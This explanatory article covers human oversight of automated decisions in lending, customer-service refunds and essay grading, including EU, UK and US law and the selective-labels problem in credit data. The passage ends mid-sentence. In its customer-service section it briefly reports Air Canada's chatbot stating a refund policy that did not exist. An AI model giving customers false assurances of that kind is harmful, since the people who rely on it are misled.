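# Human review of AI decisions in credit scoring, customer service and grading

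## Where people take part in an automated decision

In human review of AI decisions, people check, correct or take over decisions that software makes about individuals. Lenders use AI models to score loan applicants, companies use them to answer customers and settle their requests, and schools and examination bodies use them to mark written work. People still do part of the work in all of these fields. An arrangement in which a person helps produce, check or correct an automated system's decisions is called human-in-the-loop.

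"Human in the loop" is a loose term. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), points out that computer scientists mostly mean the people who help to train a model, while regulators mostly mean people who intervene in a system already running. It proposes counting anyone who significantly affects the quality of a system's decisions, at any stage of the system's life. That broad definition suits the cases that follow, because the people who prepared a model's training data may have shaped an applicant's result more than the officer who signs the letter.

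### A loan application

A bank's model uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely they are to default, and often adds a recommendation. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) lists income, credit history and the purpose of the loan as inputs; *SAFE White Paper 116*, from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research, adds employment history. The bank sets thresholds, the scores at which the system's action changes. It might approve everyone on the safe side of one threshold, refuse everyone on the risky side of another, and refer the applications in between to a reviewer, the person who examines them.

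In credit scoring, the reviewer is a loan officer or risk manager. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's account, this person weighs circumstances such as a recent job change or temporary hardship, then either accepts the system's recommendation or overrides it with a different decision. The reviewer can also suspend the model if they find that it is biased. Applicants can ask for a change but cannot make one directly.

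If a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant goes without credit or pays more for it elsewhere, and the bank loses the interest. If it lends to someone who cannot repay, the bank loses money and the borrower is left in debt. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 whose algorithms had rejected credit card applicants with good creditworthiness, without human oversight. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) explains that the fine was for neglecting the company's duties under EU data protection law. Misjudging a borrower is not in itself grounds for a fine under that law.

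### A disputed refund in a support chat

A customer writes that her parcel arrived broken and that she wants her money back, but the courier's record shows a normal delivery. The system has her message, the order and the company's refund policy, and how much it does by itself depends on how far the company trusts it. *How to automate refund requests with AI (a support-team guide)* (Indriawan, 2026), a software vendor's guide, describes the least and most automated setups. In the least automated, the software looks up the order and drafts a reply, which a human agent approves and sends. In the most automated, it checks the order against the policy, issues the refund and answers the customer by itself.

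A customer service agent who sends a reply drafted by software can change anything in it first. When the software acts alone, the customer has to reach a person to get the result changed, and companies do not always make that easy. Small (2026), in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, cites a report by the survey company Qualtrics that found nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. This figure covers every kind of disappointment, so it does not measure how often refunds are wrongly refused. Small blames the disappointment on companies that measure success by how many customers they deflect from human agents.

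Mistakes in automated customer service usually involve small sums, which either the customer or the company bears. But a wrong statement can cost more than a wrong payment. Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, according to Fortune. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a company settles only part of the matter by saying that its chatbot had no authority to promise anything. The customer may have reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. She may also have typed something that legally counts as a formal dispute, and if the chatbot does not pass it on, the company can miss a deadline that no one there knew about.

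### A student essay

Automated essay grading scores a student's text against a rubric, the written guide to what earns each mark. In Massachusetts, an essay in grades 3 to 5 can earn up to four points for developing ideas and up to three for standard English, according to the state education department's (DESE's) *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. The state combines human scorers with automated scoring.

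In Texas, a school district can ask the state agency to have a person rescore a machine-scored test. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025 and that 35% of them, about 1,900, came back with higher scores. This share is not the machine's error rate, because the district chose which tests to send and two competent human markers also disagree about essays. Results arrived weeks after the end of school, and some students spent that time believing that they had failed and might face a remedial class or lose their place in school sports.

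In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams in England, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor.

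### The human jobs, in order

Six jobs recur in these cases. They run roughly in the order in which a person can affect one particular decision.

1. **Labelling.** A label is the answer attached to a past case from which a model learns. Markers supply it for essays ("4 out of 6") and support staff for old chats. Loan labels come mostly from repayment records, although somebody had to decide how many missed payments make a default.
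2. **Tuning.** Developers adjust the model, and managers set the thresholds and the refund rules.
3. **Review before the decision takes effect.** The loan officer reads the referred application; the agent reads the draft reply.
4. **Supervision of many decisions at once.** A team leader watches the day's refunds and can halt them.
5. **Appeal.** The person affected, or someone acting for her, asks for the decision to be reconsidered, as Dallas did for its students.
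6. **Monitoring.** Analysts compare decisions with what happened later and look for drift, a change over time that makes the model less accurate. What they find goes back into labelling and tuning.

Sources disagree about which of these matters most. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, because a person can then still step in before anyone is harmed. Züger and colleagues object to definitions that stop there, because people also affect the quality of decisions when they build and revise the system. Real-time oversight is more useful for a single applicant, but when ten thousand applicants face the same badly placed threshold, correcting it while tuning the system does far more than reviewing individual decisions carefully.

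A person may also be included in an automated decision for reasons other than accuracy. Züger and colleagues cite nine roles listed by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors, including correcting the system, carrying accountability and protecting the dignity of the person affected. A reviewer who never catches a mistake could still help protect that person's dignity, but a study of error rates would not measure this.

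### Advising or deciding, approving or supervising

An automated system can either recommend a decision to a person or make the decision itself. Which of these happens in practice depends on what the person does. If reviewers accept the output mainly because it came from a computer (a tendency known as automation bias), the process is effectively automated, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. A decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and approving it without examining it does not change that. So a loan officer who signs two hundred recommended refusals without opening a file has not made those decisions, even if the bank's procedures list her as the decision-maker. Counting overrides does not reliably reveal this, because even a diligent reviewer will rarely need to override a very accurate system.

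Processes also differ in whether they wait for the person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate from a switch. At a gate, no decision comes out until somebody contributes. With a switch, decisions come out by default, and somebody has the power to stop or alter them. An agent who handles drafted refund replies is a gate, because the replies wait in the queue when the agent is away. A team leader who watches automatic refunds on a dashboard is a switch, because the refunds go through even when the team leader is away. Baum and Laux reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the gate and call the switch "human-on-the-loop". By their definition, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become mechanical, and they say explicitly that being in the right position does not make a person effective in it.

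Supervision also differs by timing. A manager can set limits beforehand, such as a maximum refund the software may give. A reviewer watching live can correct a mistake in the current case. If she instead reads the logs every Friday, she can only improve later decisions, unless the company holds its decisions back until she has reviewed them.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each case gives the strongest control but is the slowest form of review, and at high volume reviewers start approving cases without properly checking them. It also describes reviewing only aggregate performance, which works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The same work recommends combining these forms of review according to what is at stake. For example, a shop could let its system issue small refunds under supervision and require a human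 agent's approval for large ones.

The terms for human oversight are not settled. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that credit approvals typically need "human-in-the-loop" review, but in their worked example of a bank loan, they rate the risk as high and assign it to "human-in-command", in which people keep the final authority. It is safer to ask who can stop what in a given system, and when, than to rely on the label.

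### Two kinds of wrong decision

A decision can be wrongly favourable, as when a bank lends to someone who defaults, a shop refunds a false claim or an essay gets more marks than it earned. It can also be wrongly unfavourable, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The first kind tends to harm the institution and the second the individual, so an institution has a reason to tolerate wrongful refusals. Züger and colleagues describe a good credit decision, from the lender's side, as one that is at least profitable, has a low default rate and complies with the law. A wrongful refusal doesn't show up in any of these criteria unless the applicant complains or the refusal was illegal.

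Fairness between groups needs two further measures. The approval-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. The error-rate gap is the difference in how often decisions are wrong. They can come apart, as these invented figures show:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved | 74 | 50 |
| Wrongly approved | 2 | 5 |
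| Wrongly refused | 8 | 5 |
| **Approval rate** | **74%** | **50%** |
| **Error rate** | **10%** | **10%** |

The approval-rate gap is 24 percentage points and the error-rate gap is zero. In both groups, the lender refuses one in ten people who would repay and approves one in ten who would not. If the lender closed the approval-rate gap by approving 74 people in Group B, as it does in Group A, at most 50 of them would repay. At least 24 approvals would be wrong, and the error-rate gap would grow to at least 14 percentage points. When someone reports that human review made lending "fairer", it is therefore important to find out first which gap shrank.

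Real lenders cannot fill in this table because they learn only whether the people they lent to repay. This problem is known as selective labels, and it means lenders must largely estimate the row for wrongful refusals.

### What safety means in these settings

Safety here means preventing harm from wrong decisions, advice and actions. The Hamburg refusals were wrong decisions, and Air Canada's nonexistent policy was wrong advice. A wrong action is something the system does to a customer's account or money, as happened on a large scale at Meta in 2026.

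Instagram had an AI-assisted support tool that could send password reset links to people locked out of their accounts. The software did not properly check that the email address a person gave belonged to the account, so outsiders could have the link sent to themselves and log in to accounts without two-factor authentication. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta maintains that the tool worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Meta also calls its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound, because some of those resets may have come from the real owners. The larger figure is presumably an upper bound for the same reason.

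Meta's distinction matters to its engineers and made no difference to someone who lost an account, but it does affect what a reviewer could have done. A person approving each reset would have helped only if she could see both email addresses and had the job of comparing them. A person checking the chat for politeness and accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

### System, reviewer, or both

Much of the case for human review assumes that people and software make up for each other's weaknesses. The EDPS lists this as a flawed assumption about oversight, because pairing them can also combine human slowness and bias with the software's inflexibility. It cites an experiment on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some participants saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from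 a system without that design, and some saw none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones.

When a decision is yes or no, a reviewer reduces errors only by overriding more wrong decisions than right ones. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 cases and the reviewer overrides 12 decisions. If 7 of those overrides are right and 5 are wrong, 8 errors remain. If 5 are right and 7 are wrong, there are 12 errors. Even in the first case, the same reviewer working without the system might have made only 6 errors. Testing whether the system and reviewer together do better than either alone therefore requires results for all three arrangements on the same or comparable cases, with wrongly favourable and wrongly unfavourable decisions counted separately.

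## When the law requires a person

No general law requires a person to look at every decision an AI system makes. European data protection law has the oldest rules on the subject. In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for any decision that assesses a person's behaviour (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). The EU turned the idea into a general right in 1995, and it is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

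Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. Loans, refunds and essay grades can differ on each of these conditions.

### Whose decision it is

Refusing a loan or a refund and marking an exam are all decisions in the ordinary sense. It can be harder to tell who made the decision, because one company often calculates a score that another acts on.

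In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a bank had then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Accepting this argument would have left the applicant without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have owed an explanation for a decision it had not made.

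The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The facts would be different for a bank that often lends to people with poor scores after studying their income. An agency therefore cannot rely on its client having loan officers if those officers nearly always follow the score. The same reasoning might apply to a company whose software marks essays for a school that enters the marks unchanged, although SCHUFA concerned only credit.

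### Whether the effect is significant

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan case qualifies.

Keeping a customer's €30 usually does not affect her significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. It would be different if the shop's software decided that she was making false claims and closed an account she used to earn her living. A homework mark rarely has a significant effect, but a final exam mark can decide whether a student graduates or gets a university place. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 list access to education among the effects that can be significant.

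In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far for breaching Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) explains that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. This happened between 2018 and 2022, and the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

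In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority CNIL, which worked with the Dutch on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". It considers the effect significant because drivers with blocked accounts cannot take rides or earn money. That reasoning applies to both temporary and permanent suspensions.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). It also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Newsbeast, 2026, *Ολλανδία*). A small number might justify a smaller fine, but it doesn't affect whether a particular driver lost a significant income.

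### What counts as meaningful involvement

The authorities found no human reviewers in Uber's process. Lenders and exam boards usually have people involved at some stage, so the argument there is about what those people do.

Under the EU authorities' guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advise organisations to record how much people are involved and at what stage.

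The loan officer with two hundred recommended refusals to sign has about two minutes for each if she spreads them over a seven-hour day. That may occasionally be enough, since some applications have one obvious problem, but she cannot have studied two hundred files. If her screen shows only the score and the recommendation, she is not considering the relevant data however long she takes. Her authority may also be weaker than it looks if she has to justify every override to her manager but never has to justify following a recommendation, because that gives her a good reason not to override.

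If a bank sets its thresholds so that only borderline applications go to an officer, the system's outright refusals are still solely automated decisions, however carefully the officer reviews the borderline cases. The bank could avoid this by approving applications automatically and sending every proposed refusal to an officer, but officers would then have many more applications to review.

Being able to step in is not enough either. The team leader who watches automatic refunds on a dashboard could stop any of them, but she takes part in deciding only the ones she examines.

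Supplying information to a system does not amount to reviewing its result. When Ofqual's algorithm standardised exam grades in England in 2020, the regulator argued that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board staff were involved in producing the grades. Teachers had predicted grades and ranked their students, but they could not change the grade that the algorithm then produced, so the argument looks weak under the European guidelines. No court ruled on it, because the government abandoned the standardised grades within days. The argument is much stronger when a marker reads the essay alongside the system's score and can replace that score.

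These legal requirements concern a reviewer's powers and conduct. A reviewer can meet them and still miss most of the system's errors, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

### What follows if nobody was involved

The EU authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition rather than a right that people have to invoke, and the Court took the same view in SCHUFA. The difference matters because most refused applicants never learn how the bank decided. Under a prohibition, the bank can be in breach even if nobody complains.

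An organisation may make a significant decision solely by automated means only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses data about, for example, health or ethnicity, the organisation needs explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

A lender would most naturally rely on the contract exception, which requires automation to be "necessary". On a strict reading it never is, because a bank could always employ someone to decide on loans. Under the guidelines, organisations should consider less intrusive methods first, but a high volume of applications can help justify automation. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without automatic sifting. A large online lender could make a similar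 argument more easily than a small bank with thirty applications a week.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Lenders can therefore either have an officer examine a refusal before it takes effect, in which case Article 22 no longer applies, or let the model refuse and provide an officer for applicants who object. Reviewing only the objections is cheaper, but it does not help people who never object, including those who do not know that they can.

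People also need enough information to object. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could help to tell people how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

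Explaining a decision is not the same as reviewing it, but an explanation can make the review more specific. If an applicant learns that the model counted a debt she had already paid, she can contest that point and the reviewer can check it.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital law. The draft set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It also applied the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract even when a person could have made the decision, which would have settled the problem with that word in lenders' favour. Applicants would still have had the right to human intervention afterwards.

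The Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22 from its first compromise text, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi had opposed the changes and welcomed their removal.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the current definition of personal data, adds a provision on pseudonymisation and extends the deadline for reporting data breaches, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Neither that summary nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists a change to Article 22, so the Council has probably left the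 article's wording unchanged.

The European Parliament has not yet agreed a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February 2027 and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating only after Parliament has a position, and the Commission's version could come back in those talks. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing Article 22 applies.

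### The United Kingdom

The UK has already relaxed its rules further than the Commission proposed. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means if they provide safeguards. The stricter rules still apply mainly to special category data, such as health records. A British lender that uses only ordinary financial data no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract.

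The lender must still tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new law has therefore moved human review from before the decision to after it. This suits applicants who want a fast answer and are willing to challenge it, but leaves those who don't challenge it with the model's decision.

The new articles also put the test of human involvement into the statute. Organisations judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. So a lender that gives an officer little more than a detailed profile of the applicant's likely behaviour will find it harder to show that the officer decided independently. Ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

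The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these provisions, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March 2026. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It covers "solely automated" decisions and "human intervention" in separate chapters. If an exam board has a senior marker confirm each result before release, that check can affect whether the result counts as solely automated. If the board releases machine marks directly and has a senior marker look at disputed ones, it is offering human intervention, and the original marks remain solely automated.

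### The EU AI Act

Data protection law covers individual decisions, while the EU AI Act covers AI systems. The Act's main human oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. It includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, because a credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, housing or a phone line, but it exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes in institutions at every level, because marks can shape a person's education and career. An essay-marking system can therefore be high-risk even when a particular homework mark is too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task may be exempt, unless it profiles people.

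Ordinary customer service is not on the list. A company must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act does not require a person to supervise the system's refund decisions. If a customer service chatbot also assessed whether a customer could afford to pay in instalments, that assessment could fall under the credit category.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article specifically mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

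Neither article requires a person to approve every loan or read every essay. A bank could comply with the oversight duties by having a trained supervisor watch the system and intervene when something goes wrong, but if nobody examined the individual refusals, it would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank whose loan officer carefully reviews every refusal would still not meet the oversight duties if the system gave her no way to understand its output.

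These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. During the negotiations, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring and essay marking. The EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus on 29 June 2026, and the later date now applies. The GDPR's rules have applied throughout.

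### The United States

Federal credit law in the United States entitles refused applicants to reasons, but not to a human reviewer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

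A lender can meet Regulation B's duty to give reasons for a refusal without employing any loan officers, because software can produce both the refusal and the reasons. The reasons still have some of the value of the explanation in the Austrian case. An applicant told "too many recent missed payments" knows where to look for an error and can ask the lender to reconsider, but Regulation B does not require the lender to have a person review the application again.

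California's rules on automated decision-making technology come closer to the European model. The state's privacy regulator finalised them in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the relevant duties from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those on lending and educational opportunities.

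They also define human involvement more concretely than Article 22 does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The officer with two hundred refusals would fail, even with training and authority, because she does no analysis. A business that uses covered technology must generally either let people opt out or offer them an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

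The rules cover fewer loans and essays than their wording suggests. California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what banks collect about loan applicants. It also applies to businesses but not public bodies, so it does not cover a state school that marks essays automatically. Refusing a refund does not normally count as a significant decision under the rules.

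### The right to reach a person in customer service

Most refunds are too small to fall under the laws on significant decisions, so in customer service, legislators instead regulate whether customers can reach a person and how long they wait.

California's Assembly Bill 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the most detailed example. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in national gross annual revenue that serve Californian customers, wherever the business is located. According to the National Law Review, the law bars these businesses from passing off a chatbot as human and requires them to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during regular business hours, such as a menu option or a phrase typed into the chat. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day.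 After connecting them, it must try to keep any single hold to 15 minutes and total hold time to an hour.

The customer with the broken parcel could therefore leave the chat and expect to talk to someone by the next working day. If she had complained by email, web form or voicemail, the time limits would not apply. Emergencies and system outages also excuse delays.

AB 1609 gives her access to a person but does not specify what that person must be able to do. An agent who can only read out the system's refusal would satisfy the access rule but fail every test of meaningful involvement described above. The Act leaves companies free to automate the refund decision itself.

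Public authorities can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company with revenue of half a billion dollars, the deterrent depends on how violations are counted. Leaving a thousand customers waiting could cost the company almost $10 million if each were a separate violation, but at most $5,000 if they all counted as one. Customers cannot sue under AB 1609 directly, although the National Law Review notes that they may be able to sue over a breach under the state's unfair competition law.

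California's Assembly Bill 578, in force since January 2026, requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when the automated service cannot resolve their problem. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 lets customers ask to speak to a person and requires large companies to answer 95% of calls within an average of three minutes.

Time limits like these apply only to waiting, but they may make the service worse once the customer gets through. Twenty agents who spend 12 minutes on each customer can deal with 100 customers an hour. If 120 customers an hour ask for a person, the company needs four more agents, or the existing ones have to finish in 10 minutes. A manager who cannot hire anyone will press for shorter conversations, and an agent in a hurry is more likely to accept the system's refusal without checking it. A limit on holds adds to the pressure, since agents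 often put customers on hold to look into the case.

AB 1609's good-faith standard partly addresses this objection. A company complies if it adopts commercially reasonable standards designed to meet the limits, so one busy afternoon does not force its agents to rush. Appointments also let it move calls from a peak to a quieter hour, but they do not help if it has too few agents all week, because the postponed calls pile up. If courts interpret "commercially reasonable" generously, the 15-minute limit will protect customers less. Without any limits, though, a company that saves money whenever a customer gives up would have little reason to answer quickly.

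## How people label data and tune the models

Most laws on human review concern the person who sees a case last. The people who label the data and tune the model influence the result long before that, and how they do so differs between loans, essays and customer service.

### What counts as a default

A lender defines a default by choosing how late a payment must be and how long to track the borrower. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) builds its example models from a public data set of 150,000 cases, in which a default means falling more than 90 days behind. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) uses a lender's data with a twelve-month window.

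A borrower who falls 75 days behind and then catches up counts as good under the 90-day rule but as a defaulter under a 60-day rule. Someone who stops paying in month 14 counts as good if the lender looks only at the first year. A longer window catches more defaults, but the lender has to wait longer for its labels, which then describe older loans.

Analysts also choose which facts and loans to use. For ethical reasons, the people who built the models on the 150,000 cases left out age and number of dependants. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses 2012 records from the American online lender LendingClub, leaves out loans that had neither defaulted nor been fully repaid. It also points out that the amount listed for an issued loan may be what remained after LendingClub's credit department reduced it, while a rejected application shows the full amount requested. A model trained on both could mistake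 this difference in record-keeping for a difference between borrowers.

### The loans nobody made

The LendingClub records contain 53,367 issued loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications. The rejected applicants, 86% of the total, have no repayment record, a problem known as selective labels.

The problem can get worse with each new model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the simplest way to build the next model is to train it only on approved loans. If the first model wrongly predicted that people who had just changed jobs would default, the lender refuses them and never sees them repay, so the next model has no data to correct the error.

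*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data to measure this bias. The data came from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and counted a borrower as bad after at least three consecutive months of missed payments. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% turned out bad, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random.

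So Monedo's model was useful, and most of its refusals were probably right. The random group also allows a rough estimate of how many were wrong. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, and 39% of those were bad, then about 78% of the people it refused must have been bad for the overall figure to reach 66%, and the other 22% would have repaid.

Selective labels also make a model look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew every applicant's true outcome. They tested a credit model on applicants that earlier versions had accepted, as lenders usually do. The test predicted that 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but among new applicants, about 21% of the loans it approved did.

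Careful loan officers can add to the problem. Suppose an officer refuses people with a court judgment for debt, and the model's data doesn't include court judgments. Hardly any accepted borrowers then have one, so the model underestimates the risk of lending to people with the same incomes and credit histories as those borrowers. This can happen even if all the officer's decisions are good. To correct for it, the lender needs to record the court judgment as well as the refusal.

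### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Reject inference means estimating labels for refused applicants and adding them to the training data. The crudest method labels all of these applicants as bad. Another applies the existing model to them and labels those above some level of risk as bad, so the added labels mostly repeat that model's predictions.

A third method, parcelling, relies openly on human judgement. The lender groups applicants by score. If 20% of accepted borrowers in one group defaulted, an analyst might assume that refused applicants in that group are 50% more likely to default, and label a random 30% of them as defaulters. This works if the analyst is right about the extra risk, but the lender cannot confirm that from its records.

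Kozodoi and colleagues tested these methods on Monedo's random group. They measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on accepted applicants scored 79.8%. Labelling all refused applicants as bad lowered this to 66.8%, and parcelling raised it slightly, to 80.4%. The researchers' own method, which labels only a selected few refused applicants in each round, scored 81.7%.

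The researchers estimated that lenders would gain much more from testing the model properly than from training it better. Their test includes refused applicants, assigns them provisional outcomes based on their existing scores, and averages the results over many random draws. On a $375 loan, the better training method would add an estimated $2.97 in profit, while using the better test to choose what share of applicants to accept would add $29.27. These estimates assume typical US interest rates and loan sizes, and several of the researchers worked for Monedo at the time. Even so, the tenfold difference suggests that lenders should worry more about how managers set the acceptance threshold than about inventing labels.

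Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, object to "blind extrapolation" from accepted to refused applicants. To make the guesses safer, they use an outlier detector to find the refused applicants who are safest to label. This seems sensible, but it leaves out the applicants the lender knows least about. *Reject Inference* (2025) warns that if a lender has unfairly refused many members of one group, inferred labels may amplify that unfairness.

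A lender cannot check its guesses about refused applicants by scoring those applicants with the same model. *AI-BAAM* (2025) did this for small businesses in Malaysia, found that no rejected applicant scored as low-risk, and concluded that the rejections "were not arbitrary". But it trained the model on approved businesses and had no data on whether the rejected ones would have repaid. The model's scores may have matched the underwriters' decisions because both were based on the same warning signs, whether or not those signs were reliable.

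Statisticians sometimes look for a shadow variable, a fact that is linked to repayment but did not influence who got a loan. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) shows that this approach fails when the link is too weak, because the data then cannot rule out even extreme differences between accepted and refused applicants. More data helps, but a link ten times weaker requires about a hundred times as many applications.

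### Lending to a few of them at random

The lender can also test directly whether refused applicants would have repaid, by lending to a small random sample of them. Suppose it would normally refuse 6,000 people but lends to 180 of them (3%). If 40 repay, it can estimate that 22% of the 6,000, about 1,300 people, would have repaid. The sample has to be random, because the estimate will be too high if officers pick the most promising cases.

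Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this with two kinds of model on three real data sets. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. They also found that approving some of these applicants improved the quality of the lender's rejections but lowered accuracy, the usual measure of success, so a manager who looks only at accuracy would cancel the lottery.

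The cost of the experiment depends on who applies. On the terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, with half the debt lost in a default, a lender earns $65 on a repaid loan and loses $155 on a default. With a random group like Monedo's, in which 66% were bad borrowers, the lender would lose about $80 a loan, or $158,000 in total. Some of the borrowers would also have debts they couldn't pay, which is a real objection to running the experiment on large loans.

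A small lottery is also a weak test of fairness between groups. The estimate of 22% from 180 loans has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If only 20 of those borrowers belong to a minority group, the margin for that group is about 18 points, which is too wide to tell whether the lender wrongly refuses minority applicants more often.

### How examiners' marks become labels

The label for an essay is an examiner's judgement of its worth, since essays have no equivalent of a loan repayment record. Exam boards therefore try to get examiners to judge by the same standard. They write a rubric, then have markers practise on essays that senior examiners have already marked and discuss any differences in the marks. Two people may then mark each essay without seeing each other's marks. If they disagree, a third person, usually more senior, decides the mark in a step called adjudication.

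*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses expert labels for 1,376 short answers that maths teachers wrote about teaching their subject. Two experts gave each answer one of three marks, and a third decided when they disagreed.

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two markers give the same mark, but they would sometimes do so by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:
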